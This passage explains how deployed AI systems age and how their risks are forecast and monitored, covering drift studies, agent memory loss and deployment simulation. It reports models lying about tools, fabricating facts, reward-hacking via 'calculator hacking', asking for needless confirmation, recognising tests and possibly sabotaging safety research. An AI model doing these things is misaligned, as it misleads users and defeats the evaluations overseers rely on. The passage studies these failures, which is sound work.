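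| Average of past models | 87.3 | 68.8 | 41.1 | 28.6 |
| Extrapolated weights | 81.8 | 66.3 | 40.7 | 12.5 |

No method consistently beat keeping the latest model. Two scores, 92.8 and 32.8, were higher than the latest model's, but only by about one standard deviation between runs or less. Shrinking the weights matched the latest model because the best shrinking factor on these tasks was 1.0, which means no shrinking. On news text, shrinking the weights by about 4% helped a little, lowering perplexity on summaries in the second year after training from 7.66 to 7.59.

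Extrapolation failed because the last change in the weights was a poor guide to the next one. When Madaan and colleagues used future data to find the best value of α, it was often below one and sometimes negative. A negative value means the weights should have moved backwards.

The largest model tested had 770 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and most tasks had only yearly data. Still, the result is consistent with the theory. The latest model was the best available, but its performance also varied from year to year. On paper titles, it averaged 47.3% over the next six years and 43.0% in the worst of them. For language models, *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) recommends choosing training data by testing on recent text from after the training period, as the best available stand-in for the near future.

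### Is decline inevitable?

The most quoted figure on this question is that 91% of models degrade. It comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, who called the phenomenon "AI aging". They took 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices, and trained four standard types of model on each, giving 128 pairs. They then simulated 20,000 deployments, each time training on one year of data up to a random date and testing some random number of days later. They measured the relative error,

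E_rel = (mean squared error when used) / (mean squared error at training time),

so a value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled. They observed degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs.

The paper doesn't say how large or lasting a rise in error had to be to count, so the 91% is not the share of models that became unusable. Some models held steady for years. The study also had no updated model for comparison, so part of the rise could reflect later cases that were harder for any model. The error measure can also mislead, because if a share price doubles and the model's percentage error stays the same, its squared error in dollars quadruples.

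The charts of individual models show that a neural network worked well on one dataset for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. Other models kept a low median error while their worst errors grew, which a check of the median alone would miss. Some errors rose and fell with the seasons, especially when the model was trained on only three months of data.

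Vela and colleagues conclude that model aging is distinct from data drift, which can trigger it but not fully explain it. This seems right in that models differ greatly in how well they tolerate the same change. But a frozen model always gives the same input the same prediction, so its expected error can rise only if the cases change.

*Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?* (Liu and Ritter, 2022) found that a decline in performance can be avoided even when the training data is more than 20 years old. The study covered models that mark the names of people, places and organisations in text. For almost 20 years, researchers had trained and tested such models on one collection of Reuters news from 1996, released in 2003. Liu and Ritter built a matching test from Reuters articles of December 2020 and ran more than 20 models on both tests. Score changes ranged from −20.25%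 to +1.10%, and several models that had learned the task entirely from 1996 articles did slightly better on the 2020 news.

Liu and Ritter considered two explanations for the models that got worse. Researchers might have tuned their models to the old test by using it so often, or the language might have changed. The first explanation looks unlikely, because gains on the old test came with even larger gains on the new one. Most models also did better on a fresh test set drawn from the 1996 articles, although Liu and Ritter tried only one such set.

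The evidence for the second is better. Modern taggers learn first from a large body of general text, then from labelled examples. When Liu and Ritter trained ELMo, an older system, on general text from 2016–2019 instead of about 2007–2011, its performance drop shrank from 5.7% to 1.4%. Here the age of the general text mattered more than the age of the labels. Larger models of the same type also tended to lose less performance.

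A single later test set is enough for this comparison because every model was tested on the same two sets. Good results on the later set would be weaker evidence that any one model had not aged, since the 2020 articles might be easier than the earlier ones.

How much a language model's performance declines over time depends heavily on the subject matter. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how well models predicted text published before and after their release. Performance stayed stable on new Wikipedia text but declined on BBC news. An automated grader classed about 98% of the Wikipedia sample as historical and 92% of the BBC sample as recent, so the new Wikipedia pages were mostly about old subjects. Stronger models tended to decline faster, which appears to conflict with the result for name taggers. However, the two studies measure different things, and a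 model that knows a great deal about the recent past has more room to decline.

Newer models still have this problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well language models spot invented references. GPT-5.1 and three other models wrongly flagged real papers more often when the papers were from 2024–2025, with increases of 35 to 62 percentage points. The change was about a tenth as large for two Claude models with later training cutoffs. The cutoff can't fully explain this difference, because another model whose cutoff was not much earlier shifted far more.

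### Agents with a frozen model and a changing memory

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks, often over many sessions. Many agents keep a memory between sessions, and this memory changes even when the model's weights do not. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, a test of how these changes in memory affect reliability.

A program generates a long series of conversations, for example between a user and an assistant that tracks their budget, diet and schedule. In the main experiments, the user states a set of facts in the first eight sessions, and the assistant answers the same questions about them at ten checkpoints up to session 50. Other facts change over the sessions. The study covers ten memory systems and six models.

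It distinguishes four mechanisms. The table gives the losses for three memory systems that all use GPT-6 Luna. One searches the raw history, one has the model keep a notebook, and one condenses older sessions into a running summary.

| Mechanism | What the loss measures | Search | Notebook | Running summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression: details disappear as the agent writes and rewrites its memory | Facts missing from memory at session 50 | 0% | 9% | 97% |
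| Interference: similar entries crowd out the right one | Drop in accuracy on facts still in memory | 37 points | 3 points | 17 points |
| Revision: the agent misses an update | Changed facts answered with another version | 54% | 6% | 4% |
| Maintenance: an operator replaces the model that writes the memory | Extra share of stored facts lost | Does not apply | 18 points | −1 point |

No memory system had the lowest loss on all four. The notebook looks best here, but with the older GPT-4o mini it lost 76% of the facts. The maintenance figures are uncertain because the notebook's 18 points had a standard deviation of 25 points across simulated histories.

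Upgrading an agent to a newer model can also make its memory worse. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a running summary from Haiku 4.5, the share of early facts still in memory at the end was 64 percentage points lower than without the swap.

To find the source of the failures, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna the relevant passages. It then answered 97% to 98% of the questions correctly, even at session 50, so most failures came from what the agent had stored or retrieved. Questions about the history of a fact were an exception. When given the full record of 200 sessions, which contained 30 versions of a fact, the model correctly identified the current version 83% of the time but the number of versions only 6% of the time.

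These failures would be hard for a user to notice. With GPT-4o mini, the search-based agent seldom reported that it had no answer, and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. Its instructions called for only a name or number, which discouraged it from reporting that it had no answer. Agents also did worse when a task depended on a remembered fact, such as writing an email to "my gym", than when the question named the fact. The conversations are artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real agents fail, but the mechanisms would apply to any agent that has to select what to keep before users ask their questions.

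### New tools and new attacks

Changes around a model can also make it more capable. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed five kinds of improvement that developers make after initial training:

- giving the model tools, such as a web browser
- better prompts
- scaffolding, meaning software that organises the model's work into steps
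- generating several answers and selecting the best
- generating extra data for further training

"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" compares ways of improving a trained model by estimating how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a prompting method raises a score from 50 to 60, and a model trained with eight times the compute would also have scored 60, the method's compute-equivalent gain is 8. Most of the methods surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Some of the methods involve further training, which usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training but changes the weights, so their gains don't apply to a strictly fixed model.

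The estimates come from a review of other people's results on older models, but AgingBench provides a recent measurement with the weights held constant. At session 50, GPT-6 Luna correctly answered 94% of questions about early facts with the full history in view, 87% with the notebook, 62% with search and 2% with the running summary. Replacing the summary with the notebook would therefore make the assistant far more capable without changing the model.

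This matters for any test meant to show that a model cannot do something dangerous. The test covers the model only with the tools and prompts its testers had, and the result may no longer hold when somebody writes better software. Davidson and colleagues add that many different actors could make such improvements, which makes them hard to govern.

Robustness can fall in a similar way when somebody invents a new attack. Guan and colleagues class adversarial inputs, which people craft to fool a model, among the anomalies that can cause sudden failures, whereas drift causes gradual losses. Suppose testers try 50 known ways of getting a chatbot to give forbidden advice, and the best works 2% of the time. A year later, somebody publishes a method that works 40% of the time on the same, unchanged chatbot. Unless the developer adds defences, the success rate of the best known attack on a frozen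 model can only stay the same or rise, because nobody can withdraw a method once it is public.

### When society changes

Instacart's drop from 93% to 61% in March 2020 is the best-known case of a sudden change. The two percentages are the accuracy of a measure based on how many items were found in the shop. Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, describes the model slightly differently from Brecker and colleagues. In Vanian's account, the model predicted whether an item would be in stock at a particular shop, and the company suggested a replacement to the customer when the prediction was low.

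Customers had started stockpiling toilet paper, hand gel and eggs. Instacart also blames disrupted supply chains and labour shortages, which made stock levels fluctuate. Its engineers cut the training data from several weeks to at most ten days, updated the predictions every hour instead of every three, and retuned the model's settings. By June, accuracy was about 85%.

Treated as a dated-data experiment, this suggests that the updates recovered up to 24 of the 32 lost points. No retraining may have been able to prevent the loss of the other 8, because stock had become harder to predict. This estimate is rough because shopping may also have calmed down by June and the figures come from the company.

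The population a system serves can also change less dramatically. Guan and colleagues cite a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury. The models kept ranking patients by risk about as well as before, but their predicted risks drifted away from the real rates, partly because the share of patients with the condition had changed. A hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed this drift.

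Sometimes the right answer itself changes. When doctors revise a clinical guideline, the same test results may call for a different diagnosis, and a model that still gives the old one is wrong. Language models have a further difficulty because there is usually more text about an old rule than about the new one. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on questions about statutes, describes an evaluation in which eight language models did much worse on questions that needed an up-to-date verdict. They often gave outdated answers because older literature dominated their training text. A model trained after a law changes may therefore still answer according to the old law.

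In all these cases the model makes more errors, or larger ones. Risk can also rise while the error rate stays the same, since, roughly,

expected harm = number of uses × error rate × average harm per error.

Suppose the sepsis model misses 20 cases a year. While nurses check every patient hourly, a miss delays treatment by an hour on average, which adds up to 20 hours of delay. The flags seem reliable, so the hospital moves to checks every four hours, and a miss now costs four hours. The total is 80 hours, with no change in accuracy. (Staff may also lose the skill to notice what the model has missed.)

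A fixed model's risks can also change when people put its predictions to a new use. An overestimate of a house's value does little damage on a web page, but it cost the property company Zillow money when the company was buying houses based on its algorithm's estimates. The algorithm's errors had also grown. Brecker and colleagues report that nobody had adjusted it to changing market conditions, and that Zillow lost $304 million and closed its house-buying business in November 2021.

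New users can also raise the harm per error. If a recipe assistant fails to mention nuts in 1% of recipes, most people will never notice. If a clinic then recommends it to patients with severe allergies, one of those omissions could kill someone, even though the error rate hasn't changed.

A change in the law can make an output harmful even when the model is working as intended. Suppose an assistant that interviews job applicants is designed to ask every applicant about their current salary, and the state then bans the question. Comparing the assistant with its baseline would show no change, but every interview now breaks the law. To notice this, the employer has to keep track of the law as well as the model.

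## Forecasting behaviour in use from recorded conversations

The hospital with the sepsis model cannot test it on next winter's patients. A company that already runs a chatbot can do more before it releases a new model, because it has millions of conversations with the old model and can find out how the new one would have replied. Researchers at OpenAI call this deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four releases in the GPT-5 series and compared the forecasts with the models' later behaviour in ChatGPT.

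### Five steps

1. **Sample conversation openings.** The researchers pick user messages at random from recent production traffic, keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. **Regenerate the next reply.** The unreleased model answers the message in an environment that imitates the real product.
3. **Audit the replies.** An automated search looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
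4. **Freeze the graders and estimates.** For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers fix the instructions of an automated grader, a model that judges another model's outputs. The share of simulated replies it flags is the forecast.
5. **Check after release.** The same graders score a sample of the new model's real replies.

The simulation produces only one reply per conversation, so it leaves out how users would respond to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

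The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues removed identifying details and left out business accounts, programming tools and conversations with attached files, so the results mostly apply to ordinary chat. Of the 20 categories they tracked, 11 were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool.

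The team made its forecasts for the earlier releases in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### Direction and size of changes

A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know which misbehaviours will become more common. OpenAI's existing method uses "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In comparable cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

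Those percentages are 12 and 7 cases out of 13, which is a small sample. In three of the six cases the challenging prompts got wrong, they had drawn no extremist content from any of the models, so they predicted no change when the real rate rose or fell. Hard prompts can also predict the wrong direction. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to the challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing more often than GPT-5 (4.1% against 1.8%), but the rate in real use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies.

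Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour category and model release, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This figure makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. Calculated from the published GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

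The preregistered overall test compared the same two forecasts, scoring each by the probability it gave the observed counts. The simulation did not beat the assumption of unchanged rates (p = 0.66). It had the better score in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. When a new model behaves much like the old one, the old rates are hard to improve on, and the simulation adds errors of its own. The developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change.

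The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
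| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A few categories largely determined the overall score. The simulation's success in the "lying about tools" category almost exactly offset its failure in the "fabricated facts" category, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

A second preregistered test favoured the simulation over the challenging prompts (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The correction made the challenging prompts look better.

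### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

The forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It predicted a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the behaviour became three times as common. A developer relying on the forecast would have believed the problem was nearly solved.

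The audit did better on the same behaviour. When the team ran it in hindsight on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have known about the problem before release. This is only weak evidence that the audit would catch other new misbehaviours, because it comes from one fairly common behaviour.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times as big. With a median error, a forecast of 15 per 100,000 might correspond to a real rate of 10. That would be accurate enough for many decisions, but because some errors are much larger, any single alarming forecast might be an artefact of the simulation.

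### Imitated environment or changed traffic?

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because users' conversations have changed. After release, the researchers can tell these causes apart by rerunning the simulation on conversations with the new model.

In an invented example, the simulation gives a rate of 4 per 100,000 with openings from the old model's conversations and 5 with openings from the new model's, while the real rate is 20. The change in traffic accounts for a factor of 1.25 (5/4) and the imitated environment for a factor of 4 (20/5), so the forecast from the old conversations is too low by a factor of 5. The two errors can also work in opposite directions and partly cancel.

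For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. If the imitation had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, a problem they have since fixed. If they are right, later forecasts should be considerably better, but it will take another release to confirm this.

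Changes in traffic still affect the rate of misbehaviour. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI also adjusted its models' standing instructions during these periods, so changes in traffic may not explain all of the variation. The researchers had sampled conversation openings from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

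### Does the model know it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, it may misbehave more often in real use than in testing. Real conversations should contain fewer clues that the model is being tested than invented ones do. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways.

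| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A detector classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The model's written reasoning mentions being evaluated | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how people oversee it ("metagaming") | 0.84% to 76% | 0.12% |

The detector was a separate copy of GPT-5.2 that read the finished transcript. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Its false alarms on real conversations mostly involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. It classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the rate for real ones. On all three measures, the simulated and real rates were within a factor of 2.6 of each other.

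The comparison with traditional tests probably exaggerates the benefit. Many of those tests were coding tasks, whereas the real conversations came from ChatGPT and excluded OpenAI's coding product, so the detector may have been responding partly to the kind of work. The measure also shows only that a model can recognise a test when asked, not that it behaves differently in one.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell real sessions from imitations. The researchers summarised tasks from records of UK AI Security Institute staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They gave these tasks to models in a test environment, where another model played the user and made up the tools' outputs. They then showed models a real session and an imitated one and asked which was the test. Most models scored below the 50%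 expected from guessing, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, scored 62%.

The same environment was much less convincing when the task itself was suspicious. The institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research at an AI company, and the models could distinguish those sessions from ordinary coding. Their outputs often described the situation as unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues separate awareness of being tested that is caused by the environment, such as an implausible tool output, from awareness caused by the task. A more realistic environment reduces the first kind. The second may be unavoidable, but a model might also treat the same task as a possible test in real use, and the test would then still be representative.

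The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. When the models reasoned in writing before acting, the Opus preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. They caution that a model might sabotage work only when it is confident it won't be caught.

This has become a practical problem for newer models. The news outlet Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra showed much more verbalised evaluation awareness than GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which tested Astra independently, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment. Recorded conversations would help because their tasks are real, but for the same reason they contain few opportunities for sabotage.

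### Imitating tools for agents

A chatbot's next reply depends mostly on the text so far, but a coding agent's next action can depend on files, websites and services that have changed since the recording. An unreleased model with access to the live systems could cause the damage the forecast is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools instead. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used GPT-5.4 as a coding agent, and had GPT-5.5 continue them. The model imitating the tools could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services.

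To measure realism, a judge model tried to tell a real continuation from an imitated one. It mistook the imitation for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 continued its own old sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones. These results suggest that the imitation is realistic, but checking the forecast would require data on GPT-5.5's later behaviour. The original session is also less useful when the new model behaves very differently from the old one, which may be when a forecast matters most.

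OpenAI has kept using the method, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section of forecasts from internal coding sessions. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the simulation covered more than 54,000 tasks, and Astra produced about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Public conversations and simulated customers

Researchers outside the company cannot use its private traffic. The nearest public substitute is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release of their transcripts. Williams and colleagues regenerated 100,000 of its final replies with each of three models. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category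 63.9% of the time, slightly above chance.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 with real rates. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the same rate as in real use, even though the conversations are more than a year older than the model. So running a new model on old conversations can reveal a misbehaviour that doesn't appear in the originals.

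Forecasts from WildChat are weakest for work with tools, which its mostly short conversations seldom involve. By one measure, errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most relevant to agents as in the others. Outside researchers also usually can't see a model's written reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to know what the model was unsure about.

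A model can also simulate the users. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) did this in *Screen Before You Serve* for customer service agents at Nubank, a financial company. Their simulated customers respond to the agent over several turns, and software returns invented results for the agent's tool calls.

One study compared 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations for each of four versions of an agent that handles card deliveries. An automated grader applied five pass-or-fail checks. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two, and its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the real ones. With only four versions, unrelated scores would produce a correlation that high about 13% of the time. Still, a simpler simulator did much worse, ranking the best version last.

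The simulated customers also wrote far too much. The customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total in 89% of real conversations, but in only 22% of simulated ones. Experts who read a mixture of transcripts correctly identified 42 of 50 real conversations and 35 of 50 simulated ones. A simulator with this flaw can still rank versions correctly if the extra text affects all of them about equally.

Nubank then used simulation to develop a broader card management agent. In a live trial, the share of customers who finished without asking for a human was 4.9 percentage points higher than with the old agent. This result favours the new agent, but it doesn't show that the simulation predicted how versions of the new agent would differ.

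The simulation's value was clearer in a later case, when Nubank tried 29 configurations of the new agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. The model it eventually chose failed a check on retrieving information 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the model then in use. Engineers reduced these failures by rewriting the prompts. In the live trial that followed, the share of customers who finished without a human rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. The simulation exposed a fault that engineers could fix before customers encountered it, which is useful even if the simulated failure rates are wrong. But because the tool results were invented, it could not reveal faults in the bank's own systems.

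### Extrapolating to rare behaviours

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Rarer failures will usually be absent from the sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn something about such failures from a small test in which none occur.

Each prompt has some probability of producing a given bad behaviour, but a single reply shows only whether the model misbehaved that time. A tester can estimate this probability by generating many replies or, for a specific text, calculate it from the model's word probabilities. Even a prompt that the model almost always refuses may have a small chance of producing the behaviour.

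Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly the probability for the most dangerous of n prompts. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows

−log Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that the tester fits to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. Suppose Q is one in a million for 100 prompts and one in 10,000 for 1,000 prompts. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a fall of one third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase, Q will be about one in 460 for 10,000 prompts and one in 60 for 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably have shown no failure at all.

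The forecasting method was tested on prompts asking for dangerous chemical and biological information. When extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across a wider range of test sizes. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, and the method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

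Forecasts that are only accurate to within a factor of ten may still be enough for a developer to see that a problem will appear soon after release. In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer. A smaller experiment that sampled whole replies also gave accurate forecasts. All of these experiments rely on the assumption that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. People trying to misuse a model break this assumption when they learn from their failures and change their prompts.

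### What such forecasts need

Forecasting from recorded conversations requires an earlier deployment, so the first version of a product has no recordings to forecast from. Simulated customers are only a partial substitute, because configuring them can also require real conversations. Nubank set aside 4,000 real conversations to configure its simulators.

The new model's users also have to resemble the old one's. If a chatbot gains the ability to make purchases, last month's conversations will contain few requests to buy anything, and a larger sample won't help. Williams and colleagues warn that their results across similar GPT-5 models are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

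Finally, the graders have to be reliable, and the check after release cannot establish this, because it uses the same graders as the forecast. If a grader misses half of all lies, both the forecast and the measured rate will be half the true rate, and the forecast will look perfect. False alarms are a problem too when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 10 replies in 100,000 contain a certain lie, and the grader wrongly flags one honest reply in 1,000. It will then flag about 100 honest replies along with the 10 lies. In the UK institute's study, people reviewed a subset of the sessions that a grader had flagged for sabotage, and all of them were false alarms. (Statistical corrections for grader error exist, but they need a sample of cases that people have checked.)

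Several of OpenAI's graders also rely on the model's written reasoning, for instance to tell a deliberate fabrication from a mistake. If later models reason less openly, those graders will miss more cases both before and after release, and the forecasts could still match the measured rates while the true rates rise.

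## Estimating performance in use when correct answers are late or missing

Once a model is in use, a hospital can try to measure its performance instead of forecasting it. The inputs and scores are available immediately, but the labels may not be. Outcomes take a day for the sepsis model and a month for a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, and nobody labels most of a chatbot's replies. Statistical methods exist for each of these situations, but methods that use fewer real labels require more assumptions.

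### Comparing inputs

The cheapest check compares current cases with those from the baseline period. A common measure is the population stability index, which sorts cases into bins and adds up, over the bins,

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) · ln(new share / old share).

Suppose 50% of the hospital's patients used to be under 60, 30% were between 60 and 75, and 20% were older. The shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. The index is (−0.1)(−0.223) + 0 + (0.1)(0.405), or about 0.063. By convention, analysts treat values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a large shift, so this change would not raise an alarm.

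The index does not account for sample size, whereas a two-sample test gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing had changed. A chi-squared test on the same shares gives p = 0.46 with 50 patients in each period, and p below one in a million with 1,000 in each. For a continuous measurement such as pulse, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Other tests can compare images or whole patient records, but they need more data as the number of dimensions grows.

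None of these checks shows whether the model has become less accurate. If it is 92% accurate for the youngest group, 90% for the middle one and 88% for the oldest, the change in ages lowers its overall accuracy only from 90.6% to 90.2%. But if the ages stay the same and a new treatment protocol cuts accuracy for the oldest group to 60%, overall accuracy falls to 85% while the index for age stays at zero. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar pair of cases for sepsis. An influx of young adults does not harm the model's predictions, because the training data contain many young adults and their risk is easy to predict, whereas a new microbe that makes children especially ill does.

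Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2024), in *McUDI*, checked how well alarms based on changes in input data match real changes in performance. They used models that predict disk and computing-job failures, and counted a batch as drift if its error rate differed significantly from the previous period's. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests flagged 72% of the drift batches for disks and 90% for jobs, but correctly left only 9% and 0% of the batches without drift unflagged. The average of the two rates was 41% for disks and 45% for jobs, below the 50% that flagging every batch would score.

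Large samples probably explain part of this. With 100,000 records in each batch, a gap of about 0.6 percentage points is statistically significant, but most models can tolerate a change that small. When Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues tested only the inputs that mattered most to the model, the share of no-drift batches recognised rose to 44% for disks, but only to 1% for jobs.

Guan and colleagues describe a similar check on a model's outputs, such as its average confidence or how often it predicts each outcome. This check is unaffected by changes in inputs that the model doesn't use, but it can also miss a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, because the outputs may stay the same.

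### Estimating accuracy without labels

Evaluators can also estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence. If the sepsis model is well calibrated, its answer of "no sepsis" for a patient with a 5% risk has a 95% chance of being correct, and averaging these chances across all patients gives the expected accuracy. Suppose the 170 flagged patients have an average risk of 47% and the other 830 an average risk of 2.4%. The model should then be correct for about 80 of the flagged patients and 810 of the others, or 89% overall.

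This works only while the model stays calibrated. In the earlier example of a new virus that causes fever but seldom sepsis, the scores don't change, so the estimate is still 89%, but the true accuracy is 83%. Garg and colleagues, who proved that no method can work under every kind of shift, proposed a variant that doesn't need calibrated probabilities. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. The estimated accuracy on new cases is then the share of them above the same threshold. This method would also fail in the virus example, because the confidence scores stay the same.

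Newer methods, such as the one in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), are designed to detect a harmful rise in errors over time. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that label-free monitors rely on difficult-to-check assumptions about the model's calibration or about the error rates of the labels they fill in. These monitors also tend to need many cases. In one experiment, the researchers gradually added noise to images until the model's error rate passed the permitted limit at step 600. A monitor that received one true label per step raised an alarm at about step 800, but the label-free monitor never did.

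Label-free estimates are still useful for deciding where to collect labels first. They are most believable when the mix of patients has changed and there is good reason to think nothing else has.

### Labelling a random sample

The hospital can avoid these assumptions by drawing recent cases at random and finding out the correct answers. Suppose it wants to detect a fall in accuracy from p₀ = 90% to p₁ = 87%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, it needs

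n = [(1.645·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]² ≈ 670 labelled cases.

The number grows quickly for smaller changes, rarer outcomes and smaller groups.

| What the hospital wants to detect | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falling from 90% to 87% | 670 |
| The same fall, if the 90% comes from a test set no larger than the new sample | 1,400 in each |
| Accuracy falling from 90% to 89% | 5,700 |
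| Accuracy falling from 90% to 87% in a group that makes up 5% of patients | 670 from that group, or about 13,400 drawn from all patients |
| Share of sepsis cases caught falling from 80% to 75% | 420 patients with sepsis, or about 4,200 drawn from all patients |

A random sample of 670 patients would include only about 34 from the 5% group. With so few, the hospital could reliably detect a drop in accuracy for that group only if it fell to about 75%. To protect small groups, the hospital has to sample them deliberately.

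Analysts can also save labels by choosing the cases the model is least certain about, since it makes more errors on them. The error rate among those cases is therefore higher than the model's overall error rate. To estimate the overall rate, analysts have to give every case some chance of selection and weight each selected case by the inverse of that chance.

### Checking every week

The calculation above is for one test on one occasion. If the hospital runs an independent 5% test every week on a model that hasn't changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. The hospital could divide the 5% among the 52 tests, but each test would then need much stronger evidence to raise an alarm. Repeated looks at the same growing sample are not independent, so the chance of a false alarm is lower than 93%, but it is still above 5%.

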